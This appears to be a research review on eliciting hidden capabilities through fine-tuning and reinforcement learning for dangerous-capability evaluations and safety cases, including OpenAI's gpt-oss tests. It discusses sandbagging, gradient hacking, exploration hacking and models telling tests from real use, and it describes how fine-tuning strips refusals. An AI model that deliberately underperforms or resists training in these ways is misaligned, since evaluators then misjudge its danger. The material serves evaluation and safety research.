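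Training may also leave rare underperformance uncorrected, because it responds to the average loss. If a model underperforms on one example in 200, correcting this would barely lower the average. These rare cases matter when a single success would be enough to cause harm.

Training may also fail to converge. Redwood Research considers a model that carries an internal state from one step to the next and learns on the job by updating it. Training such a model on a long task requires passing a correction signal back through every step. If each step shrinks the signal by 1%, only about 0.004% remains after 1,000 steps. The model might have learned to learn over several days, and that ability might extend to a month, even though nobody could train it on month-long tasks directly. A failed training run would then show a limit of the training method. This case is speculative and depends on an architecture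 that most of the experiments described so far did not use.

However, ordinary models also acquire abilities from their prompts. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) found that, overall, models could generalise more flexibly from information in the prompt than from the same information given through fine-tuning, with some exceptions. So a team that fine-tunes a model on a set of papers without success should also try putting the papers in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues did with abstracts.

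### Optimal demonstrations from the same distribution

Evaluators can rule out many of these problems if the training and test data meet the strict condition of being independent and identically distributed, meaning that every example is a separate draw from the same source. *When can we trust model evaluations?* (Hubinger, 2023) describes randomly splitting a set of multiple-choice questions on biological weapons, fine-tuning on one part and testing on the other. Because only chance decides which questions are used for training, it is very hard for a model to learn to answer those questions well and still fail the others on purpose.

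*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn et al., 2024) considers how to argue that a system won't cause a catastrophe by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It discusses preventing sandbagging by fine-tuning the model on examples of optimal behaviour from the same distribution as the test. The examples have to come from a source at least as capable as the model at its best. If the developer collects them from a model that is already sandbagging, they will teach the model being fine-tuned to do badly too.

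The demonstrations also have to be optimal for the particular model, and an expert's perfect solutions may not be. Balesni and colleagues give the example of hard physics problems that a model could solve either by deriving an exact answer or by writing a simulation. Suppose the model would score 70% by simulating and 30% by deriving (the numbers are illustrative). After training on a hundred flawless derivations, it might derive every answer and score 40%. The team would see that its derivations had improved and report a ceiling of 40%, even though the model could already score 70% before training.

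Finally, the model must be unable to resist the training. To resist supervised fine-tuning, a model would have to gradient hack, which means behaving during training in ways that steer the updates to its own weights. Hubinger expects this to be very difficult, since the model would have to predict how changes to its weights would affect its thinking. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* adds the indirect argument that several hundred steps of fine-tuning undid safeguards even though their developers had full control over the training, and that a model trying to protect itself would have fewer options. The post limits this argument to models of roughly human-level ability, and notes that better methods of making models resistant may yet appear.

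The requirement that training and test data match is easy to meet for multiple-choice questions. It fails once a model writes out its reasoning or acts in several steps, because each step then depends on what the model has already written, and not on what a demonstrator wrote. Suppose that at each step the model has a 1% chance of doing something no demonstrator would. At one step a minute, a task of three hours and twenty minutes has 200 steps, and the chance of staying within the demonstrated situations throughout is

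$$0.99^{200}\approx 0.13$$

For a task ten times as long, the chance is about two in a billion. Once the model has left the demonstrated situations, it may have to recover from a mistake it made an hour earlier, and experts who never made that mistake can't have shown it how. More worryingly, a model that recognises its own writing could tell a demonstration from a test, and behave well only in the demonstration.

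So the condition can't strictly hold for tasks lasting hours or days. Balesni and colleagues make the same point about multi-step tasks, and leave open whether the mismatch would let advanced models sandbag. Evaluators can come closer to meeting the condition. Redwood Research describes a proposal by Fabien Roger in which people take over from the model at irregular points, so that the demonstrations include situations the model created and the model can't predict whose text comes next. This requires experts who can continue half-finished work well. Taylor and colleagues doubt that anyone can produce ideal demonstrations for open-ended tasks such as research.

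The model's own best attempts would suit its strengths better as training data than an expert's would, but if the model has failed every time, the team has no successful attempts to train on.

Some evaluators deliberately fine-tune on tasks that differ somewhat from the test tasks, because training on the test task may teach the model something new and they want to know what it could already do. The model could then underperform on the test tasks but not on the training tasks. For an upper limit on danger, it is safer to train on the same kind of task as the test and accept that the score may overstate what the model could already do.

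### When reinforcement learning has nothing to reward

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but its failures are easy to misread. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models with three billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on a puzzle called Countdown. The player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of identical training, Qwen got about 60% right and Llama about 30%.

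Llama originally failed because of the training procedure, not because it was close to its limit, at least on this one puzzle. After Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on worked examples of habits such as checking a result and abandoning an approach that isn't working, the same reinforcement learning brought it up to Qwen's level. Examples that showed these habits but reached wrong answers worked just as well, so Llama didn't need to see correct solutions. When the reasoning in the examples was empty or consisted of placeholder text, the score stayed at about 30% to 35%.

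The problem is worse when a model never succeeds before training. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four reinforcement learning methods all failed on a task that the base model couldn't solve even occasionally. Two of the methods still failed when run for about five times as long. All four worked when the base model started with a success rate of about 20%.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a similar failure on programming problems, and a way around it. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, made no progress. The researchers then trained the model for a while with partial credit for each test passed, and went back to the original reward. For about 450 more steps, under 1% of the programs passed every test, so a team that stopped at step 400 would have recorded a failure. Then the success rate rose suddenly,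 and the final model solved nearly all of the problems.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for such plateaus. On a long problem, the few rewards a weak model gets come mostly from lucky guesses that reach the right answer through wrong steps. Reinforcing these guesses teaches the model almost nothing, so its score stays near zero until it can complete the steps reliably, and then rises quickly.

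Before training a model, evaluators can take the precaution of measuring how often it succeeds in several attempts, which requires little compute. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that the higher this rate was for the base model, the higher it generally was after reinforcement learning. If the rate starts at zero, a failed run adds little to what the evaluator already knew. A failed run is more surprising when the starting rate was reasonable, and the evaluator should then look for a fault in the set-up.

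A model might also resist reinforcement learning by deliberately never trying the actions that would earn a reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) successfully trained models to do this. They also found that current leading models can reason explicitly about doing it when the models know enough about their training.

### What 20 failures prove

Repeating a failed run gives a more precise result, though about a narrow question. Suppose a team runs one procedure 20 times, with newly drawn examples and a new random seed each time, and the model misses the target every time. If the procedure succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

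$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.139$$

So the team can say with 95% confidence that the procedure's success rate is below 13.9%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a given side effect. For trials with more than 30 patients, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the approximation 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of patients, and warns that seeing no side effects doesn't show that a treatment causes none.

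A limit of 13.9% is not very reassuring if an attacker can try more than once. The last column below assumes the true rate equals the limit.

| Failed runs | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten more runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 45.1% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 77.6% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 39.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Repeated attempts by one trained model count as only one test of the training procedure. If a team trains one model and it fails all 20 attempts at the task, the 13.9% limit applies to that model, while the limit for the training procedure is 95%.

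Most importantly, the calculation covers only the procedure that the team repeated. If Gandhi and colleagues had trained Llama 20 times in the original way and got about 30% each time, they could correctly have put that procedure's chance of reaching 50% below 13.9%. A few examples of good habits would still have taken the model past 50%. More repetitions would have lowered the limit, but it would have been no more relevant to someone who thought of using those examples.

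Varying the settings helps a little. If the team picks a learning rate at random for each run, the limit applies to the whole random search. But if only 5% of the range works, 20 random choices will all miss it 36% of the time, while an attacker who knows the right setting will succeed on the first try. Nobody can test every procedure, and there is no general way to find the best one, because the shortest program for a task is uncomputable.

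### Checks that make a failure more informative

The most useful check is a positive control, in which the team applies the same procedure to models that are known to have the ability but don't show it. Suppose the team initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its own model has the ability. If the procedure misses the ability in half of the models that have it, a failure lowers that probability only to 33%. If the procedure misses it in 5% of them, a failure lowers the probability to about 5%.

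The formula for repeated failures also gives the number of controls needed. If the procedure recovers the ability in all of 5 controls, the team can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 45.1%. With 20 controls, the limit is 13.9%. Even at that limit, a failure would lower the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to about 12%. These limits assume that the controls are a random sample of the kinds of models at issue, which they seldom are. Taylor and colleagues say that they used too few test models (ten) and blue teams (one) for any statistical guarantee.

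Controls can also show that a method doesn't work. Taylor and colleagues' blue team tried training models to comply with harmful requests, a method that had brought out hidden abilities in earlier studies. The models almost stopped refusing, but none of their scores improved, not even those of the two models the red team had trained to underperform. An evaluator who had used only this method on an unfamiliar model could not have concluded from its failure that the model lacked the capability.

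A control has to resemble the model under test. Qwen's success at Countdown showed that Gandhi and colleagues' training worked, but Llama's failure under the same training was still misleading. Redwood Research recommends several dissimilar controls, in case deliberately hidden abilities respond to training differently from others. Even then, controls can only test for abilities that someone has already observed, so an ability that no known method brings out can't have a control.

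Failed fine-tuning is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability when several methods have been tried, provided they are likely to fail for different reasons. Supervised fine-tuning can fail because the demonstrations are poor, reinforcement learning because the model never succeeds, and prompting because the model doesn't cooperate. If all three fail, along with combinations such as a few demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning, the evidence is much better than if one method fails at three learning rates. Repeating each method with several seeds guards against a single unlucky run.

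Measuring the score at several amounts of data and several points in training is better than relying on one final score. If the score is still rising, the team stopped too soon. A flat curve is weaker evidence that more training or data wouldn't help. On the programming problems, the score was flat for 450 steps before it jumped, and a score that is flat at a few dozen examples may also rise with more. Giving partial credit, for instance for each test that a program passes, helps because it may reveal progress before the model completes any task.

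Lastly, the team should test with far more data than the attackers it is concerned about would have. If they would have 1,000 examples, testing with 10,000 allows for the possibility that they will choose theirs better. The s1 results suggest that more data can make up for poor selection, but it can't be relied on to make up for a poor method. Five times as much training did not help a model that had no successes to learn from, and Llama needed a different kind of example for Countdown.

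## How would a data estimate support a safety case?

If fine-tuning with ten times the attackers' data fails to elicit a capability, that result is only one piece of evidence. To use it in a safety case, a developer has to connect it to a claim about harm, and a reviewer has to see where that connection might fail. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. It uses fine-tuning near the bottom of the argument, as evidence that the testers would have found a dangerous ability if the model had one.

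### An inability argument for cyberattacks

*Safety Cases* sorts safety arguments into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference (accepting the word of a credible AI adviser). Goemans and colleagues chose an inability argument because that kind is the simplest and best understood. Inability arguments probably won't work for much more capable systems, though. *Safety Cases* points out that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would likely have some of the dangerous abilities that an inability argument has to rule out.

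The top claim in the template is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. For known types of attack, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer lists the easiest ways to cause serious harm, each with an actor, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with technical training but little knowledge of security looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
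2. The developer claims that the system can't raise this person to the level of an apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience in security.
3. Proxy tasks stand in for the real attack. Here they are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text.
4. The system scores below the threshold that corresponds to an apprentice.
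5. The testers brought out the system's full ability, as far as this actor could.

The fifth claim is that the testers tried at least as hard as the actor could be expected to, and that the model did not deliberately underperform. Supervised fine-tuning is evidence for both. If the score stays low after training on good demonstrations, poor prompting is a less likely explanation, and a sandbagging model would have had to resist the training. Goemans and colleagues would add transcripts for an independent reviewer to check, and regular monitoring of public leaderboards for better methods.

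They also list defeaters, which are reasons why a step in the argument might fail:

- Some actors keep their improvements secret, so the leaderboards may be out of date.
- A state may have better demonstrations than the testers, such as a private database of software weaknesses.
- The demonstrations may not suit the model, or the training may fail to converge or to generalise.
- A sudden jump in capability might allow a model to resist fine-tuning.

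For the first two, Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold low enough that an unexpected improvement wouldn't make the system dangerous. They leave the others to a fuller case. In 2024 they thought it very unlikely that the leading models could sandbag. That looks less safe to assume now, since *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models as increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use.

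The template gives each actor a budget but does not specify how many examples the testers should use. The person in the main example has up to $1,000 and several weeks, while a well-resourced state may spend between $10 million and $1 billion on one operation. At $4 per hour for an H100, $1,000 would pay for the s1 training run about 35 times, or for restoring the filtered knowledge to the largest protein model about 12 times. But if an expert charged $500 a day and needed a day for each demonstration, $1,000 would buy only two demonstrations. When demonstrations are that expensive, the argument depends much more on the data requirement than on the price of compute.

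### Two budgets stated in compute

OpenAI worked from a stated fine-tuning budget before it published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to the company's High level of capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

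For the tests described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect relevant data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for compute. At $4 per hour, $1 million buys 250,000 hours on an H100. They set no corresponding limit on the number of examples.

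For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning and gave it a web browser. The training data included public and internal biology questions, and laboratory protocols into which the model o3 had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on capture-the-flag challenges, because a brief trial of supervised fine-tuning and of better software around the model had achieved little. The resulting model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology benchmarks and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and its safety group concluded that gpt-oss was also below High.

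This was a demanding test of methods and compute, since Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's most effective techniques. How demanding it was on data is less clear. They note that a novice probably couldn't have built some of the datasets, but a state laboratory might have better ones.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, set a budget at the other extreme, about $32 for eight hours on an H100. They did not let the attacker use a stronger model or outside knowledge. Within that budget, the attacker could give the model more attempts or longer ones, refine the prompts or the surrounding software, or retrain the model on its own successes. These changes could raise an open model's success rate on capture-the-flag challenges by more than 40% of its starting value. The test had only 36 challenges, all from a competition for high-school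 students, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the result shows that a very small budget can matter.

A compute budget makes sense for cybersecurity, where attackers can check their attempts automatically. For tasks without such a check, the developer would also need to state how many examples the actor could get.

### Why a low data requirement works in two directions

Suppose the testers have 200 demonstrations of a task and an outsider could assemble 2,000. If eliciting the ability takes only 20 demonstrations, the testers will probably discover it. If it takes 50,000, neither the testers nor the outsider will elicit it. The dangerous case is a number in between, such as 1,000, because the outsider will then elicit an ability that the testers missed.

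If abilities of this kind usually take few examples to elicit, a failed attempt to elicit one is stronger evidence that the model lacks it, because the testers would probably have found it. But if the model does have the ability, many outsiders can elicit it too. Donoway and colleagues say that actors with limited resources may be able to elicit a latent capability, whereas teaching a new one presents a higher and more predictable barrier. Once the testers have found a latent ability, the developer can no longer argue that people who can train the model are unable to use that ability, and has to rely on control or trustworthiness instead.

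How much this matters depends on who can train the model.

**Closed models.** If the developer keeps the weights secure and offers no fine-tuning, a low data requirement mostly helps the safety case, because testers can fine-tune the model but users can't. Users can still put a few dozen examples in a prompt, so testers should try that too. The safety case also has to cover theft, because anyone who steals the weights can fine-tune them.

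**Fine-tuning services.** A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service can limit the number of examples, so its safety case can rest partly on control. A limit of 1,000 examples helps if the ability takes 50,000 to teach, but not if it takes 20 to elicit. The limit also has to apply to each customer's total, or a customer could train on 1,000 examples and then train the resulting model on another 1,000. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists further defences, including filtering the customer's data, evaluating the trained model, and moderating its outputs. For an ability that takes only 20 examples to elicit, the safety case would have to rely mostly on these defences, which can also fail. Tse and colleagues note that customers can override a hosted model's safeguards through fine-tuning.

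**Open weights.** A low data requirement damages a safety case most when the model's weights are open, because the developer controls neither the fine-tuning examples nor the use of the model. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers of an open model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. A professional team could remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, which an ordinary user could then run without any training data. Even a developer worried mainly about lone amateurs therefore has to consider the best-equipped group that might publish a modified model.

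### A worked example with a tenfold margin

Consider a developer who wants to release a model's weights and is worried about one dangerous task. The developer estimates that the actor of concern could assemble 2,000 demonstrations, and that the model would become useful to this actor at a score of 50% on a proxy task. After fine-tuning on 2,000 demonstrations, the model scores 24%. After 20,000, it scores 31%. The developer claims a tenfold margin and writes the case as follows. (All the figures are illustrative.)

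| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| A model scoring below 50% would not be useful to the actor | Scores of people with known levels of skill; expert judgement | Partial help may be enough to cause harm |
| The actor can assemble at most 2,000 demonstrations | Prices, number of available experts, search of public sources | A stronger model could write more; someone may publish a dataset |
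| The testers' procedure leaves the model below 50% at 20,000 demonstrations | Repeated runs at several dataset sizes | The scores may be unrepresentative, or the test questions too hard |
| The actor's best procedure needs no less than a tenth of the data that the testers' procedure needs | Trials of other methods; tests on models known to have a hidden ability | The testers may have missed a better method |
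| All of this will hold for the next two years | Forecasts; monitoring of new methods | The weights are public, so the developer can't withdraw them |

The fourth claim carries most of the weight. In the notation introduced earlier, the developer needs to show that *N\*_B*, the smallest number of examples that would be enough under any procedure the actor could afford, is more than 2,000. The failed test shows only that *N_A*, the requirement under the testers' procedure, is more than 20,000 (assuming that more data never lowers the average score). Let *e* be the number of times more data the testers' procedure needs:

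$$e=\frac{N_A}{N^{*}_B},\qquad\text{so}\qquad N^{*}_B=\frac{N_A}{e}>\frac{20{,}000}{e}$$

The right-hand side is at least 2,000 if *e* is at most 10. Using a tenfold margin therefore means assuming that nobody within the budget can get the same result with less than a tenth of the testers' data.

Sometimes no margin is large enough. With poor demonstrations, *N_A* may be infinite even if a few good ones would be enough.

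*Safety Cases* also recommends a margin of safety, but measures it by the difficulty of the tasks the system can do. Developers should probably report both this margin and the margin in data. In the example, ten times more data raised the score by only 7 points, and the model remained 19 points below the target. If the model had scored 49%, the margin in data would still be tenfold, but the case would be much weaker.

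### What could use up the margin

An actor with better demonstrations could need fewer of them than the testers estimate. The s1 results suggest that a well-selected set might work as well as one almost 60 times larger, though an actor with only 2,000 examples would have too few to select from unless someone else published a selected set. The testers can measure part of the effect by training on the best 2,000 of their own 20,000 examples, but they can only guess at the effect of data they don't have.

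Reinforcement learning could make the number of demonstrations irrelevant. In Wei, Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, the attacker needed practice challenges and a way to check the answers, but no worked solutions. A limit of 2,000 demonstrations would not have constrained that attacker. The testers can try to elicit the capability by running reinforcement learning with the actor's compute budget. *Safety Cases* considers a failure here weaker evidence than a failure of supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage a model to explore intelligently.

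The actor may also have plenty of data on related tasks. Wallace and colleagues point out that training for harmless purposes, such as general science or ordinary security work, could produce dangerous ability as a by-product. Greenblatt and colleagues found that their locked models recovered their ability in one branch of mathematics after training on another. If related data helps here too, an actor with 2,000 demonstrations of the dangerous task might also be able to use a million public examples of similar tasks. The testers can measure this effect by adding related data to their training set, but they have to assume they picked the right kind.

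A stronger model could provide far more than 2,000 demonstrations, as one did for s1. For a dangerous task, the stronger model may refuse or its developer may notice, so the testers should measure how many usable answers they can get from publicly available models. If they can get many, the second claim in the table fails. However, an actor who can already get good answers from a stronger model may have little reason to train this one. The testers also can't measure what models released next year will write.

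Tools and documents can raise the score without more training, as abstracts in the prompt did for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. Tse and colleagues make the same point about search tools. In the example, suppose access to a library of papers adds 27 points. The actor then reaches 51% with 2,000 demonstrations, and the developer's failed test at 20,000 did not rule this out because it left out the library. More computing time when the model is used can also raise the score. According to AISI, raising the compute limit for AI agents in a test changes how capable they appear. Testers can measure these effects if they use the tools and running time that the actor would have.

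Better methods may also appear after release, and the developer can only forecast them. If the data needed for a given result halved every year, a tenfold margin would last about 3.3 years. If it fell to a quarter of the previous year's amount every year, the margin would last about 1.7 years. Nobody has established which rate, if either, is realistic for dangerous tasks. Redwood Research suggests combining forecasts with monitoring, but when the weights are public, monitoring can only warn people about a problem.

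These effects can also combine. If better selection halves the data requirement, related data cuts what remains to a third, and a new training method halves it again, the actor needs one-twelfth of the original data. Three modest improvements would use up the whole margin. The combined effect might be smaller, because related data may help less when the demonstrations are already good. Testers can try combinations they know about, but there are too many to try them all.

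Some evidence suggests that people who measure the margin for their own claim overestimate it. *TamperBench* (2026) cites an observation that inventors of defences against harmful fine-tuning often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers found resistance to only several hundred. A correction of that size could easily eliminate a tenfold margin. It would be sensible to have an independent team try to disprove the fourth claim before release, with full access to the weights and any method it chooses.

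### Comparing a new model with models already public

Even if the actor could elicit the ability from the new model, releasing that model might add little danger, or "marginal risk", if a public model were already just as useful. Tse and colleagues think the marginal risk is minimal when an open model only provides what is already cheap and accessible, though they note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available.

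For fine-tuning, the comparison should probably be between data requirements. Suppose an existing public model needs 5,000 demonstrations to reach the target and the new one needs 500. Both score zero before training, so comparing their untrained scores would show no difference. But an actor with 2,000 demonstrations would fail with the old model and succeed with the new one. The release would make no difference to an actor with 100 demonstrations, who would fail with both, or to one with 10,000, who could already succeed with the old model.

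The gpt-oss tests provided some of the evidence such a safety case would need. Wallace and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with three open models already public: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In outside tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average than the DeepSeek model with browsing. OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to significantly advance biological capabilities in open models, because on most evaluations another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

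Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same harmful training, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what those models could do at worst. For their decision, this erred on the side of caution, because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But the comparison doesn't show whether gpt-oss needs more or less data than the other models. To find out, testers would have to train all the models with the same procedure at several dataset sizes. Even then, the result would apply only to that procedure, because another one might suit one of the models better.

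A comparison with the latest public model can also conceal a gradual change. Suppose each new release needs 30% less data than the previous one. Each step looks small, but after seven releases the requirement has fallen from 5,000 demonstrations to about 410:

$$5{,}000\times 0.7^7\approx 412$$

Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound across releases that each look acceptable. A developer could guard against this by also comparing every new model with a fixed older one, and by setting an absolute limit that applies regardless of how the models compare.

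### Should developers state safety as a data budget?

A stated data budget gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge. "We used state-of-the-art elicitation" is hard to dispute without knowing every available method, but an expert can judge whether an attacker could get only 2,000 demonstrations. A budget also gives testers a stopping point, at least for the amount of data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that there is always some way to improve a model's performance, so there is no clear limit to how much elicitation testers should do. It proposes matching the effort of a motivated bad actor, and considers going further probably too cautious and a poor use of effort.

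Another advantage is that the claim is easy to refute. If anyone reaches the target with 1,500 demonstrations and the resources allowed to the actor, the case fails. For a fine-tuning service, the developer can also enforce the budget directly.

The main objection is that something other than data may limit the attacker. An attacker who can check outputs automatically may need processors instead of demonstrations, and one with a good search tool may need neither. A large data requirement can also sound more reassuring than it should. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A requirement of 20,000 examples is no obstacle if somebody has already put them online.

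A safety case can also be more precise than its evidence justifies. Goemans and colleagues deliberately left their risk threshold qualitative, because connecting test results to a numerical one would suggest a rigour that the field doesn't have. Buhl and colleagues use a numerical threshold in their illustrative case, where the risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. Failing to elicit a capability by fine-tuning can't by itself show that the risk is anywhere near that low, however often testers repeat the test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says it is unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst behaviour when people can realistically tamper with it.

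A data budget seems worth stating, but only together with the actor's assumed compute, tools and time. It is most useful when demonstrations are expensive, no automatic check exists, and the developer controls the training. For cyberattacks, compute is usually the better measure.

The budget also needs an expiry date. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative case includes a margin for additional training and allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the software around the model. A developer with a closed model or a fine-tuning service can write a new case when such allowances run out, and restrict access if the new case fails. The margin for open weights has to cover the whole period in which people might use the model, because the developer can't undo the release.

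## What do developers and regulators test and require today?

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous fine-tuning could make the model. It had little earlier work to draw on. According to Wallace and colleagues, developers of recent open models had estimated harm by how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates describe only the model as released, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

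### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI's researchers therefore began by removing the refusals. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut the refusal rate to nearly 0%. With slightly adjusted settings, the model kept its scores on tests such as GPQA.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the fine-tuned model's gains in biology to the removal of refusals and to the web browser. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored about 0% because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model beat an expert baseline of roughly 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had built a training set for that skill.

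In cybersecurity there were no refusals to remove, and fine-tuning achieved much less. OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges at high-school, university and unclassified levels, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The model could search the web, so the researchers blocked every site they could find that contained solutions. Its score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In five simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps, every model scored zero unless it got hints.

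The browser hardly helped here. The model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful with it in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in working independently, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on that kind of work, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that a little more training on security didn't add much.

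They also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3. They then had gpt-oss reword the solutions and trained on those too, in case the other model's style was the obstacle. Neither version helped, nor did letting the model choose the best of several next steps. None of these methods gained more than four percentage points. The researchers extrapolated from the scores to estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code for weaknesses, but probably not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

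These failures are fairly good evidence, because the methods would probably fail for different reasons. But 264 challenges is a small training set, and it contained no examples of previously unknown weaknesses in real software. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge both points, and add that more elaborate software around the model might have improved its scores. They also used a separate set of challenges to decide when to stop training. This is normal practice, but it could end training before the kind of late jump in performance that other researchers have seen after hundreds of steps with no improvement.

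OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the data from several other biological datasets. To test whether the halving mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but whose data OpenAI hadn't cut in this way. They removed the refusals from both, and o4-mini did no better on biology. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore get no quick gains from training gpt-oss on more biological text. That may be true of ordinary biology, where the data was only halved. But the comparison doesn't show what would happen if an attacker restored the documents that the filter removed, which Wallace and colleagues list as a possible source of further gains.

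### What other developers reported

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about elicitation for one model each. Anthropic and OpenAI reported using helpful-only versions of their models, which lack the training that makes a model refuse. They also varied the running time and gave the models tools. Google DeepMind reported using prompting, tools and surrounding software for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba is "Not Mentioned".

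Three of those five entries concern Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 and GLM-4.6, which have open weights. Fine-tuning tests matter most for open-weight models. Developers may run tests without publishing them. The comparison also dates from November 2025, so it doesn't show whether the developers of newer open models have followed OpenAI's example.

Google DeepMind reported a budget for running the model, but not for training it. On tests of machine learning research, it compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours in each case. On cybersecurity tests, it allowed 10 to 50 attempts. Figures like these let outsiders judge how hard the testers tried, and developers could report fine-tuning in the same way.

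### Closed models without their refusals

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good example of current practice for a closed model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has two main levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or can complete the whole process without people.

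For the High tests, OpenAI used the ordinary model and adjusted the scores for refusals. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%. Counting its refusals and evasive answers as correct raised the score to 90%. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested the model, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Astra would have scored 86% by that method (38 of 44 questions), which is also above the threshold.

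The adjusted score, which OpenAI describes as a conservative upper bound on performance, is one only in a narrow sense, because OpenAI adjusts for questions that the model refused but not for those it got wrong. On questions about errors in published protocols, for instance, Astra scored 41%, or 45% after adjustment, against a threshold of 54%. Training it on examples of such errors, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, might raise its score to the threshold.

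For the Critical tests, OpenAI also used a helpful-only version, because it had trained the ordinary model to refuse many of the relevant tasks. Three of the tests have results for both versions:

| Test | Ordinary Astra | Helpful-only Astra | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
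| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Removing the refusals made little difference. That isn't surprising, as the tasks are harmless stand-ins that the ordinary model was mostly willing to do.

The tests supply the model with data. In the first, Astra got laboratory measurements for about half of 411 mutations and had to predict the measurements for others. In a fourth test, on packaging genes into a harmless virus, it got 5,000 labelled sequences and could write programs to analyse them. It scored 0.528, below the threshold of 0.600. Such tests measure what the model can do with a given amount of data when its own weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning Astra on the same 5,000 sequences might give a different result.

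OpenAI's capability assessment describes the use of prompting, surrounding software and the helpful-only version of the model, but does not describe any training on the tested tasks. OpenAI warns that the results are a lower bound and that further prompting or fine-tuning could reveal more capability.

How much this matters depends on the test result. In cybersecurity, Astra found several unknown weaknesses in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, with no expert guidance. That version of the browser lacked some of its usual protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. OpenAI classified the model as Critical, so it had to justify the release by the model's safeguards. Better elicitation couldn't have changed that classification.

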